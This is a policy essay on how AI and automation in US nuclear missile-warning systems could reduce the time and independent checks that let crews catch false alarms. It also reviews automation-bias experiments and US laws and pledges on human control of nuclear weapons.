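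Four command posts seem to provide four checks on a warning, but that depends on where their data comes from. Suppose each post would notice a false attack nine times out of ten. If the posts worked from separate data and made unrelated mistakes, a false attack would get past all four only once in 10,000 times. If the error entered before the network copied the picture to the posts, all four might well miss it together, and in the worst case that would happen once in ten times. Even if only 5 percent of errors entered that early, the overall chance of missing one would be

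0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

This chance is about 51 times as high as it would be with separate data. In 1979, officers could check the warning against direct sensor feeds. In June 1980, the faulty chip sent different numbers to different posts, which made the error easier to notice than a more consistent fault would have been.

Software that combines reports can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that in a crisis the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any warning arrives, and that a satellite report and a radar report are each 100 times more likely if there is an attack. Two independent reports raise the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. But if one faulty program produced both reports, the second adds nothing. The probability is then only about 9 percent, though software that assumed the reports were independent would still show 91 percent.

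### Filtering out false missile tracks

The best-documented use of machine learning in American missile warning is a filter for the infrared satellites. The Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the service's crews track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only five or six real events a month. That seems low given the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, so the two figures may count different things.

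The filter classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as speed, altitude and motion. In a study of more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event. If it performed as well in service, the crews' load would fall from about 217 possible events a day to 43.

The Space Force did not publish how many of the tracks were real, and how reassuring the study is depends on that number. If the mix was the same as in daily operations, there were only about 83 real events, and a perfect score on 83 cannot rule out a filter that misses 3.5 percent of launches. If half the tracks were real, the same score would rule out a miss rate above about 0.006 percent.

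The filter would probably be most useful against false signals that don't move like missiles, possibly including the sunlight on clouds that caused the alarm Petrov doubted. It would not have rejected the Norwegian research rocket, which really was a rocket, and it could not catch false data that entered the system after the filtering step.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes a human step. Sodders writes that it is meant to reduce the false events operators see. Anita McCorvey, who proposed the project, wanted to minimize what operators must read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, in January 2024 that the system would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, with a note that they did not look like real missiles. Operators can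 catch the filter's mistakes if it only adds a note, but not if it hides the tracks.

The tracks that pass the filter matter more to the risk of a mistaken launch than the ones it removes. On the published figures, all the real tracks pass and only a fifth of the false ones do, so a track that passes is about five times as likely to be real as an unfiltered one. About 240 false alarms would still pass for every real event. An operator who then checks a track's speed and altitude is repeating the filter's work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

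The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gives 2025 as the date for installing it at the ground stations of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the current warning satellites. There seems to be no public announcement that this happened.

The Space Force did announce a new ground system called FORGE. According to Space Operations Command, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software on September 23, 2025. The command described the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention machine learning. In April 2025, Space Systems Command had awarded a $259 million contract for further work on processing the satellites' data.

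FORGE will handle data from the current satellites and from new ones in several orbits. Space Systems Command says it will also be used for missile defense, technical intelligence, and civil and environmental monitoring. A shared system is easier to update and defend than a collection of old ones, but a mistake in the shared software could affect reports from several kinds of satellite at once. The ground radars would matter more as a check in that case, because they detect missiles by a different method and, as far as the public descriptions show, do not depend on FORGE.

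### Combining satellites, radars and intelligence

A more ambitious plan would also use the radars. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, called for proposals for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, AI software that would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. The call closed on September 24, 2026. DIU wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone" and update its models of foreign weapons in real time.

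DIU wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts must carry confidence scores and be usable whether an analyst approves each step, a person supervises and steps in if necessary, or the process is fully automated. The software must also be able to pass results directly to other machines that carry out command-and-control tasks.

The call does not mention nuclear warning, and DIU has not publicly announced a winner. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defense, where operators must decide quickly when to use scarce interceptors. Speed is easier to justify there because firing an interceptor by mistake, which costs money and leaves one fewer for the next attack, is much less serious than launching a nuclear weapon by mistake. But the data would come from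 the same kinds of sensors that nuclear warning uses, and good missile-defense software would be an obvious candidate for nuclear warning later.

Pentagon strategy already points toward automating the assessment of warnings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the 2022 plan for connecting command systems across the armed forces. The plan has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI at the center of the second. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with the other command systems.

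DIU included a safeguard against double counting. The software must show its reasoning and the origin of its data, so an officer could in principle discover that two reports came from one source, but might not check during an alarm.

### What commanders say about AI

Senior officers have consistently said that humans must make the final decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. One reason he gave for using AI was an overwhelming flow of sensor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

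A month later, Cotton said that if a president described what he wanted done, Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. That speed would be valuable in a fast-moving war, but if no missiles are in the air, the longer wait gives officers time to object.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel discussion among Air Force and Space Force officers. Major General Ty Neuman, who ran planning at the command responsible for the bombers and land-based missiles, called speed "probably the most critical thing". He also insisted on keeping a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and there may be no way to tell from the output that the data is corrupt.

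Neuman's reason is good, but it requires more than a person at the end of the process. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the data behind it is corrupt either, so that person needs the raw data or a telephone line to someone who has it. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised on the same panel that the human who decides to use a nuclear weapon will always be the president. This does little to protect against a false warning, because the president is the person in the chain least able to check a sensor.

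Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, has put more emphasis on warning. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he told an intelligence conference that data from space sensors and intelligence sources must be fused to detect threats better. He said AI could detect signs of change long before an analyst would, leaving more time to warn leaders, but promised that it would not replace people for key decisions. Correll also complained that too much intelligence stays inside individual agencies. That separation slows everyone down, but it also keeps one agency's mistake from spreading immediately to the others.

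Outside observers disagree about how far this has gone. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority. They also noted that China had publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In the same month, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gave a more alarming account, based on contracts and commanders' statements. It reported that AI was entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch and those that identify what to attack to prevent one.

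Both accounts could be right, because much of the work on warning software belongs to programs for satellites, missile defense or intelligence. The Pentagon could therefore give nuclear AI low priority and still end up with machine learning in its nuclear warnings.

Predicting launches would also create false alarms that are harder to rule out. If a satellite wrongly reports a launch, officers can wait to see whether radar detects any missiles. Radar can't test a prediction that a country is about to launch, because there would be no missiles to detect yet even if the prediction were right.

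### Warning times in China and Russia

China also wants faster warnings. In its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon wrote that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. China's large ground radars could then confirm the alert, probably in time for China to launch a counterstrike before the first warheads landed.

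These times are close to American ones. In 1985, Marsh allowed two and a half minutes for the satellite system to report and evaluate a launch. China achieved its times by building satellites and radars, and the figures are not evidence that it uses AI to assess warnings. They suggest that a Chinese leader could now face the same choice as an American president, between acting on a warning from one kind of sensor and waiting for data from another. Comparable official figures for Russia are hard to find.

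### Faster assessment and the calls between sites

Supporters of AI in warning systems expect it to improve accuracy as well as speed. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or recognize odd readings from a faulty sensor. This could settle some alarms before anyone called a conference, though it would not have helped in June 1980, when the sensors were working properly.

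Automating the assessment of warnings would save less time than the talk of speed suggests. In Marsh's timeline, software that instantly evaluated the satellite data and produced NORAD's level of confidence would save only about a minute. The longest wait is for the radars, and no software can shorten it.

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, argue against automating the assessment of warnings. They imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report and can no longer check each warning against the raw data, as he used to. They argue that an algorithm that gives only a yes or no answer on whether an attack is under way will correctly give "no" almost every day, so operators will come to trust it more than they should. They also expect training to be difficult, because launches are rare and simulated ones depend on intelligence that may be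 wrong. A model trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one.

The argument about rare launches is only partly convincing. The satellite data available for training software includes plenty of real rockets from tests, space launches and wars, but no nuclear attack on the United States. Software can therefore become very good at recognizing missiles without anyone knowing how well it would recognize an attack. Agahi also warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

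The table compares what each side expects at the main human steps.

| Human step | Possible gain from software | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| An operator judges a track | Far fewer false tracks to read | Access to the raw data |
| Officers compare satellite and radar | A combined picture in seconds | Two separate opinions, if both sensors pass through one program |
| NORAD calls the sensor sites | Automatic detection of a faulty sensor | An answer from someone looking at different equipment |
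| The commander states a level of confidence | A score that testers can check against past launches | Doubts about anything the score leaves out |

The calls to the sensor sites are probably the most valuable of these steps and the easiest to lose, because they could stop without anyone abolishing them. If the screen already showed a combined result with 97 percent confidence, calling a radar station to ask what was on its own display might come to seem a waste of time.

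There is no public evidence that the assessment of missile warnings has been automated. *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (Shafran, 2026) reports that people still stand the missile warning watch in Cheyenne Mountain, as they have without a break since 1966. But the job as the Space Force describes it leaves them little room to doubt a warning. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a profile of a warning officer, says that time shrinks from minutes to seconds after the first alert and that there is "no room for hesitation".

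### How to find out which side is right

Processing speed is easy to measure, but it does not settle the disagreement, because software might resolve 99 false alarms in two seconds each and make the hundredth more convincing. More useful measures are the share of false warnings that a crew has not rejected when the decision time runs out and the share of real attacks that it wrongly rejects.

The military could run the same warnings past crews using the old equipment and crews using the new, without telling them which warnings were false. Some errors should begin at a sensor, some in the shared software, and some in the equipment that passes on the results. The last two kinds matter most because they test whether anyone still has an independent way to check a warning. The crews should be free to telephone the sensor sites, and the testers should count how often they do.

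The effect to look for may be small. By Barrett and colleagues' formula, if software saved a minute in an apparent attack by land-based missiles, a 14-second increase in the average time to resolve a false alarm would cancel the benefit.

If the old system left 1.3 percent of false alarms unresolved, such a test would need about 1,800 false alarms on each system to have a good chance of detecting that the new one had doubled that rate. For submarine attacks, where the formula leaves 40 percent unresolved, about 400 on each would be enough to detect a rise to 50 percent.

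Published tests are far smaller. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a tool for infrared satellite data that includes a filter for false data and a way to compare new tracks with old ones. The designers trained the tool on synthetic data and tried it with six Space Force operators. A test with six people can show whether a tool is usable, but not how often it would mislead a crew. DIU's call favors companies that can show large improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but it sets no target for how quickly an operator should be able to discover that the software is wrong.

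## Experiments on time pressure and trust in automated advice

No public test is large enough to show how missile warning crews would respond to a machine's error, but researchers have run related experiments on cadets, doctors, students and online volunteers. These experiments bear on two assumptions behind the case for friction: that people find more errors when they have more time, and that they still check a machine's assessment when given one.

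### A president with 15 minutes

The experiment closest to a real nuclear decision is a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, which Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes in *The Nuclear Biscuit*. The participant plays the president, learns that missiles are coming and has 15 minutes to respond. The strike options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute, IFSH in Hamburg. Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

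Kütt told the Guardian that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond" (excerpted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*). In a seminar summary, the Program on Science and Global Security concludes that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide during an incoming strike. The results also lend some support to Blair's view that the process pushes presidents toward launching. If he is right, extra minutes would prevent fewer mistaken launches than the probability models assume.

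The public descriptions of the simulation mention no version with more time, so it can't show how much difference extra time would make. They also give neither the number of participants nor the number who asked whether the warning might be false. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and the interviews afterwards under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, for release in December 2025. Arithmetic of Compassion's reading list, *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, still lists a related paper by Weiner, Kütt and others as a manuscript. The number of participants who doubted the warning would be more useful for studying friction than the number who chose each strike.

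### Following a wrong machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each round, people had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the five easier rounds, they had ten seconds and a partly obscured view of the aircraft. In the five harder rounds, they had seven seconds, and one identifying feature was completely hidden.

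People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. The rate was three to four percentage points higher in the harder rounds, but it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from having three fewer seconds and how much from the worse view. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it was often reasonable to change an answer on the advice of anyone who claimed to know more.

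Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when an algorithm advised them. The figure rose to 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and reported it in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, and civilians in 9.0 percent. In the easier rounds where the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent.

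This is evidence against the claim by Falcone and colleagues that training and trust in the organization make automation bias especially prevalent in the military, but it is not conclusive. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they can't separate the effect of military training from differences in who goes to West Point. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI.

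Another of their results looks less reliable. They report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm disagreed with the person. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and the algorithm gave advice in 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it probably includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept an answer that the algorithm had just confirmed would then count as rejecting correct advice.

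How often people reject good advice matters because doing so can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air defense missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

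Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that doctors both accepted wrong advice from a simulated AI and rejected correct advice. The doctors diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Each group had only about 20 doctors, and the experiment did not assign their levels of trust, so something else may explain part of the difference.

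Warning officers would probably have more reason than these doctors to trust their software. The simulated AI was right only about 70 percent of the time and the cadets' algorithm only about half the time, and a military would not accept software that bad. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. But warning officers know that every past report of a nuclear attack on their country was false, which gives them a reason for doubt that the cadets lacked.

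In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers may help predict which systems they would accept, but not whether they would notice when one was wrong.

### Less time to decide

The cleanest test of a time limit comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then saw the same images with an AI's estimate at least two weeks later. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

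The researchers counted how often wrong AI advice turned a correct judgment into an incorrect one, using a 25 percent threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7 percent each. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of four percentage points.

The countdown did increase the specialists' average error when the AI misled them, from 19 percentage points to 28. It also moved their estimates closer to the AI's overall, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

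The same experiment also gives some support to the case for automation. The countdown raised the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The sample was too small to establish that the AI helped more under time pressure, but its overall benefit was clear. However, a machine that makes people more accurate on average can still mislead them in some cases, and the average gain would matter little if one of those cases were a false warning of a missile attack.

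Other studies suggest that the order of advice and decision matters, as well as the time available. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) found that people in a hurry relied too much on AI advice that appeared before they had made their own decision. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and led people to use the advice less appropriately. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less.

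Higher stakes made people slower in two experiments, but did not clearly make them better at judging an AI's advice. In the 2024 study, people who stood to lose money took 40 percent longer over their first decision and 10 percent longer to consider the AI's advice, but this had little effect on how well they used it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake also took longer, yet tended to accept more wrong advice. These results may not carry over to a warning officer, who would presumably be more careful than a volunteer because a mistake could start a war. The stakes in both experiments were trivial by comparison. Still, the results make it risky to assume that fear of a terrible mistake will help an officer notice errors.

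### Making people wait

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, deliberately added friction to automated advice. They analyzed results from 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or commit to their own answer. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before they accept advice.

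| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Waiting, clicking or deciding first | 27% | 48% |

The added friction recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. The table combines the three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so there is no good evidence that making people wait works better or worse than making them decide first. Participants also tended to do worst on cases the AI got wrong when they trusted the system most and most wanted to keep using it. If warning crews are similar, their preferences would be a poor basis for choosing a safe console.

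Srinivasan and Thomason tested a delay after the advice. Volunteers, about 30 in each group, answered school science questions with an AI's help. Whenever a volunteer's trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, the program showed the AI's answer but blocked a final decision for ten seconds. With this delay, people followed wrong advice less often and answered more accurately. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice saying that the AI was "thinking" did not stop people from rejecting good answers. A pause may therefore help most when people have something specific to check.

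Waiting does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. The three forcing methods it tested failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had similarly found that people who do enjoy it got most of the benefit. A military that relied on pauses would therefore need officers who like to question things, and Major Hering's career suggests that the Air Force has not always wanted such officers.

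Longer waits are not necessarily better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on chatbots in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much a burden. Nobody has found how much friction would suit a warning crew, and the right amount probably differs between a routine alarm and an apparent attack.

These experiments also leave out the arrival of new evidence, which made delay useful at Mount Hebo and during the Kurile launches. The volunteers who waited 30 seconds over a picture of a meal received no new information, so the experiment tested only whether thinking longer helps, which is closer to Petrov's situation. The results probably understate the value of a delay during which radar data might arrive.

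Making automated advice easier to check may help more than allowing extra time. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only if checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Srinivasan and Thomason found that an argument against the AI's answer could also help. They gave volunteers a real language model as an assistant, and when a volunteer's trust was high, the program showed a reason why the model might be wrong, if it had one. At those moments, people followed 42 percent of the model's wrong answers, compared with 56 percent without this help. In a warning center, a direct sensor display or an open telephone line could similarly help staff check automated advice.

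### Testing a whole relay chain

None of these experiments tested a relay chain. The participants worked alone, so nobody passed an error to a colleague, telephoned another site or used up time that someone else needed. They were mostly volunteers with a few minutes' practice, while duty officers train for years and work under rules about what they must report.

Wargames include more of the crisis, but researchers usually use them to study escalation. RAND's 2020 wargame on machine-speed decisions focused more on escalation than on checking a warning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises and found systematic differences between them. This finding is useful to anyone who might take a model's advice, but it does not show which errors a human officer would catch.

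A better experiment would use teams of five: two sensor operators in different places, two command-post officers and a leader. Each team would face one apparent attack, either real or false, with a fixed time of impact. The researchers would vary how long a report takes to reach the leader, with slower reports leaving less time to decide, as in reality. They would also vary whether contrary evidence arrives during the delay, and whether the officers see the software's assessment before or after they record their own.

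If slow teams caught more false alarms even without new evidence, thinking time would have some value of its own. If they did better only when new evidence arrived, the benefit would come mostly from the evidence. The test would have to include warnings of real attacks, because otherwise a team that dismissed every warning would get a perfect score. In some runs, the leader should order a launch and then learn that the warning was false, to test whether a cancellation reaches the crew in time. None of the experiments described here tests the part of the chain between the leader and the crew.

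Such a test would need about 1,500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 64 to 48 percent in the share of false alarms that teams accept, the improvement that Buçinca and colleagues found. That is about 150 teams with the delay and 150 without it, before adding any scenarios in which the attack is real. Giving each team several false alarms would reduce the number of people, but the teams would soon learn to expect them. The military could collect the cases for less money by adding occasional false alarms to the drills that its crews already run, as long as the crews did not know which drills contained one.

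## Rules, safety reviews and planned delays

No nuclear-armed government is publicly known to have set a minimum time for checking a warning or an order. Several have promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but that promise protects a useful delay only if it covers the steps where people find errors and requires that those people not be rushed.

### What the promises cover

The Biden administration made the broadest promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made nearly the same commitment that year in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Informing" covers the officers who assess a warning, and "executing" covers the launch crews. However,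 neither document defines a critical action, and an officer who approved a computer's conclusion after two seconds would still meet the requirement for human involvement.

In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made a narrower commitment in Lima, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the steps before and after that decision, so China could automate its whole assessment of warnings, and the United States its whole transmission of orders, without violating the Lima commitment. That commitment was a political statement with no means of verification. Russia has not publicly joined either commitment.

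A month later Congress wrote a policy into law. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an archived copy of the text, lists what the use of AI should not compromise: the working of the weapons, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The list explicitly covers authentication but not the assessment of warnings. Congress listed stronger early-warning networks among the opportunities that AI offers. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning as long as final authorization stays with people. The law therefore protects the transmission of orders more carefully than the assessment of warnings, the stage at which officers caught the false alarms of the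 Cold War.

Congress may go further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense act in June that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would also require that operators can supervise and interrupt military AI systems. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed the same month. A separate bill, S. 4113, would stop the Defense Department from using AI to "execute" a launch, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. This might reach further down the chain, depending on whether sending an order counts as executing it. In mid-October, the House had passed its own defense bill, but the Senate version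 was still the committee's draft, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

| Text | Steps before the decision | The decision | Steps after it | Mentions time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review and joint pledge with Britain and France, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
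| Section 1638, December 2024 | Not by name | Only indirectly | Yes | No |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Only general rules for military AI | Yes | Only general rules for military AI | None reported |
| S. 4113 | No | Not directly | Launch and detonation | None reported |

A government could give its president two minutes to decide instead of 20 without breaking these rules. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that human control may mean little if AI has shortened decision time so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for turning the broad principle into operational safeguards.

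The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which might help more than its ban. If the repository recorded who found each error and how many minutes that took, it would supply the times missing from NORAD's published counts. Liang mentions no such requirement.

### How governments came to choose speed

Officials have often knowingly chosen speed. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying the American system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. In 2021 a national commission on AI wrote that data usually passes from a sensor "through a series of humans" to a weapon, and predicted that AI would automate some of the stages in between. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the commission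 was referring to both nuclear and conventional operations. But the commission also wanted a public promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

Congress came closest to deciding openly about time in 2018, when it ordered the study by Chambers and colleagues. The House had wanted a study of relying less on launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate changed the subject to how to give the president more time. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises. They advised keeping the ability to launch promptly. They also recommended preparing advisers better, making forces and communications more likely to survive an attack, and getting earlier intelligence about an enemy's preparations.

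They also noted that in a large attack even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, and suggested that the United States prioritize reducing false alarms and keep using several independent sources. This is a good argument for putting the reliability of warnings ahead of their speed. But the unclassified study mainly considers how much time the president gains or loses, and does not calculate how many of the minutes lower in the chain go to finding errors.

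Other choices changed the time available as a side effect. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991 because the Cold War was ending, which added hours to one part of the American response. The later decision to put a single warhead on each land-based missile met arms-control limits and made the missiles less attractive targets. It probably also reduced the pressure to fire them early.

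During the Cold War, American watch teams tracked the routine behavior of Soviet nuclear forces every day, so officials had some context before any warning arrived. Chambers and colleagues found that this practice had declined. The decline left presidents knowing less about whether an attack was likely, though no official seems to have chosen that outcome.

Scott Snook, a former army officer who studies organizations, called a similar process "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The units had gradually adapted their procedures to their own daily work. Each change made sense within its unit, and the mismatch between units became obvious only when they had to rely on one another.

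Snook used "drift" to describe practice that moves away from written rules, so the term doesn't fit an approved program to replace a console. It would fit the telephone calls to sensor sites if officers gradually stopped making them. Approved programs can still produce the same result as drift. Suppose a warning center has four minutes in which someone could telephone with a correction, and six offices each cut 20 seconds from that time. Each office can truthfully report a small change, but together they cut the time for a correction by half.

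### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Because it covers the whole system, it is the most obvious way to notice those six small savings together.

The United States held a nuclear safety review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Many accounts credit it with the coded locks that the Navy later added to its missile submarines, whose crews could previously have launched without a code from outside. If so, a review has already led the military to add a deliberate step to the launch sequence. In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the warning system, and nuclear command, control and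 communications. That mandate was broad enough to include the loss of time for checking. Very little about the results is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers timed any of the steps.

In the NTI essay, Williams argues that AI calls for a new kind of review because commercial firms develop it largely outside government control and it can affect many parts of a nuclear system at once. Its developers rarely understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that tests would show whether it worked, but Williams doubts that either assumption still holds.

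This case is persuasive about what a review should cover, because a review limited to NC3 would miss any intelligence or missile-defense software that shaped a nuclear warning. The essay is less convincing when it calls AI's role in nuclear operations an "emerging reality", because its examples come from conventional fighting in Ukraine and Iran.

To find lost friction, reviewers would have to time the command chain before and after each change, list every point where a person can still stop a message, and check whether a correction can reach people before they act on an error. They could hardly publish the results, since a list of the slowest steps would also help an attacker. The public, which does not currently know whether such reviews happen, might learn only that one took place.

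Other countries would need reviews too, since a Russian or Chinese mistake could be just as dangerous. On November 9 and 10, 2026, former American officials and NTI staff met Chinese experts in Beijing for a third round of unofficial talks on the subject. According to NTI, they worked on shared principles for such reviews and compared views on how AI might change them.

Formal agreements are a long way off, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle to agreement than people think. Militaries adopt new technology slowly, and many testing standards for commercial AI are already public, so governments could cite them in an agreement without revealing secret programs.

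### Bombers that turned back

Under Positive Control, the best-known planned delay, American bombers that had taken off on a warning turned back at a set point outside Soviet territory unless they received a second order. This removed the risk that a cancellation would arrive too late, because the bombers turned back without one.

However, an enemy who jammed the radios could turn back a real counterattack. A recallable launch also looks much like an ordinary one to the other side. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying toward its borders. The procedure also could not work for missiles.

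Engineers could fit missiles with devices to destroy them in flight, as they already do for test launches. The usual objection is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the whole American response. The default would also be worse than with the bombers, because a missile would continue to its target unless a destruct command reached it.

### Decide under attack

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld proposed a delay that would work for missiles because it would come before launch. Winnefeld, a retired admiral, had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wanted to give the president an alternative, called "decide under attack", to launching at once or doing nothing.

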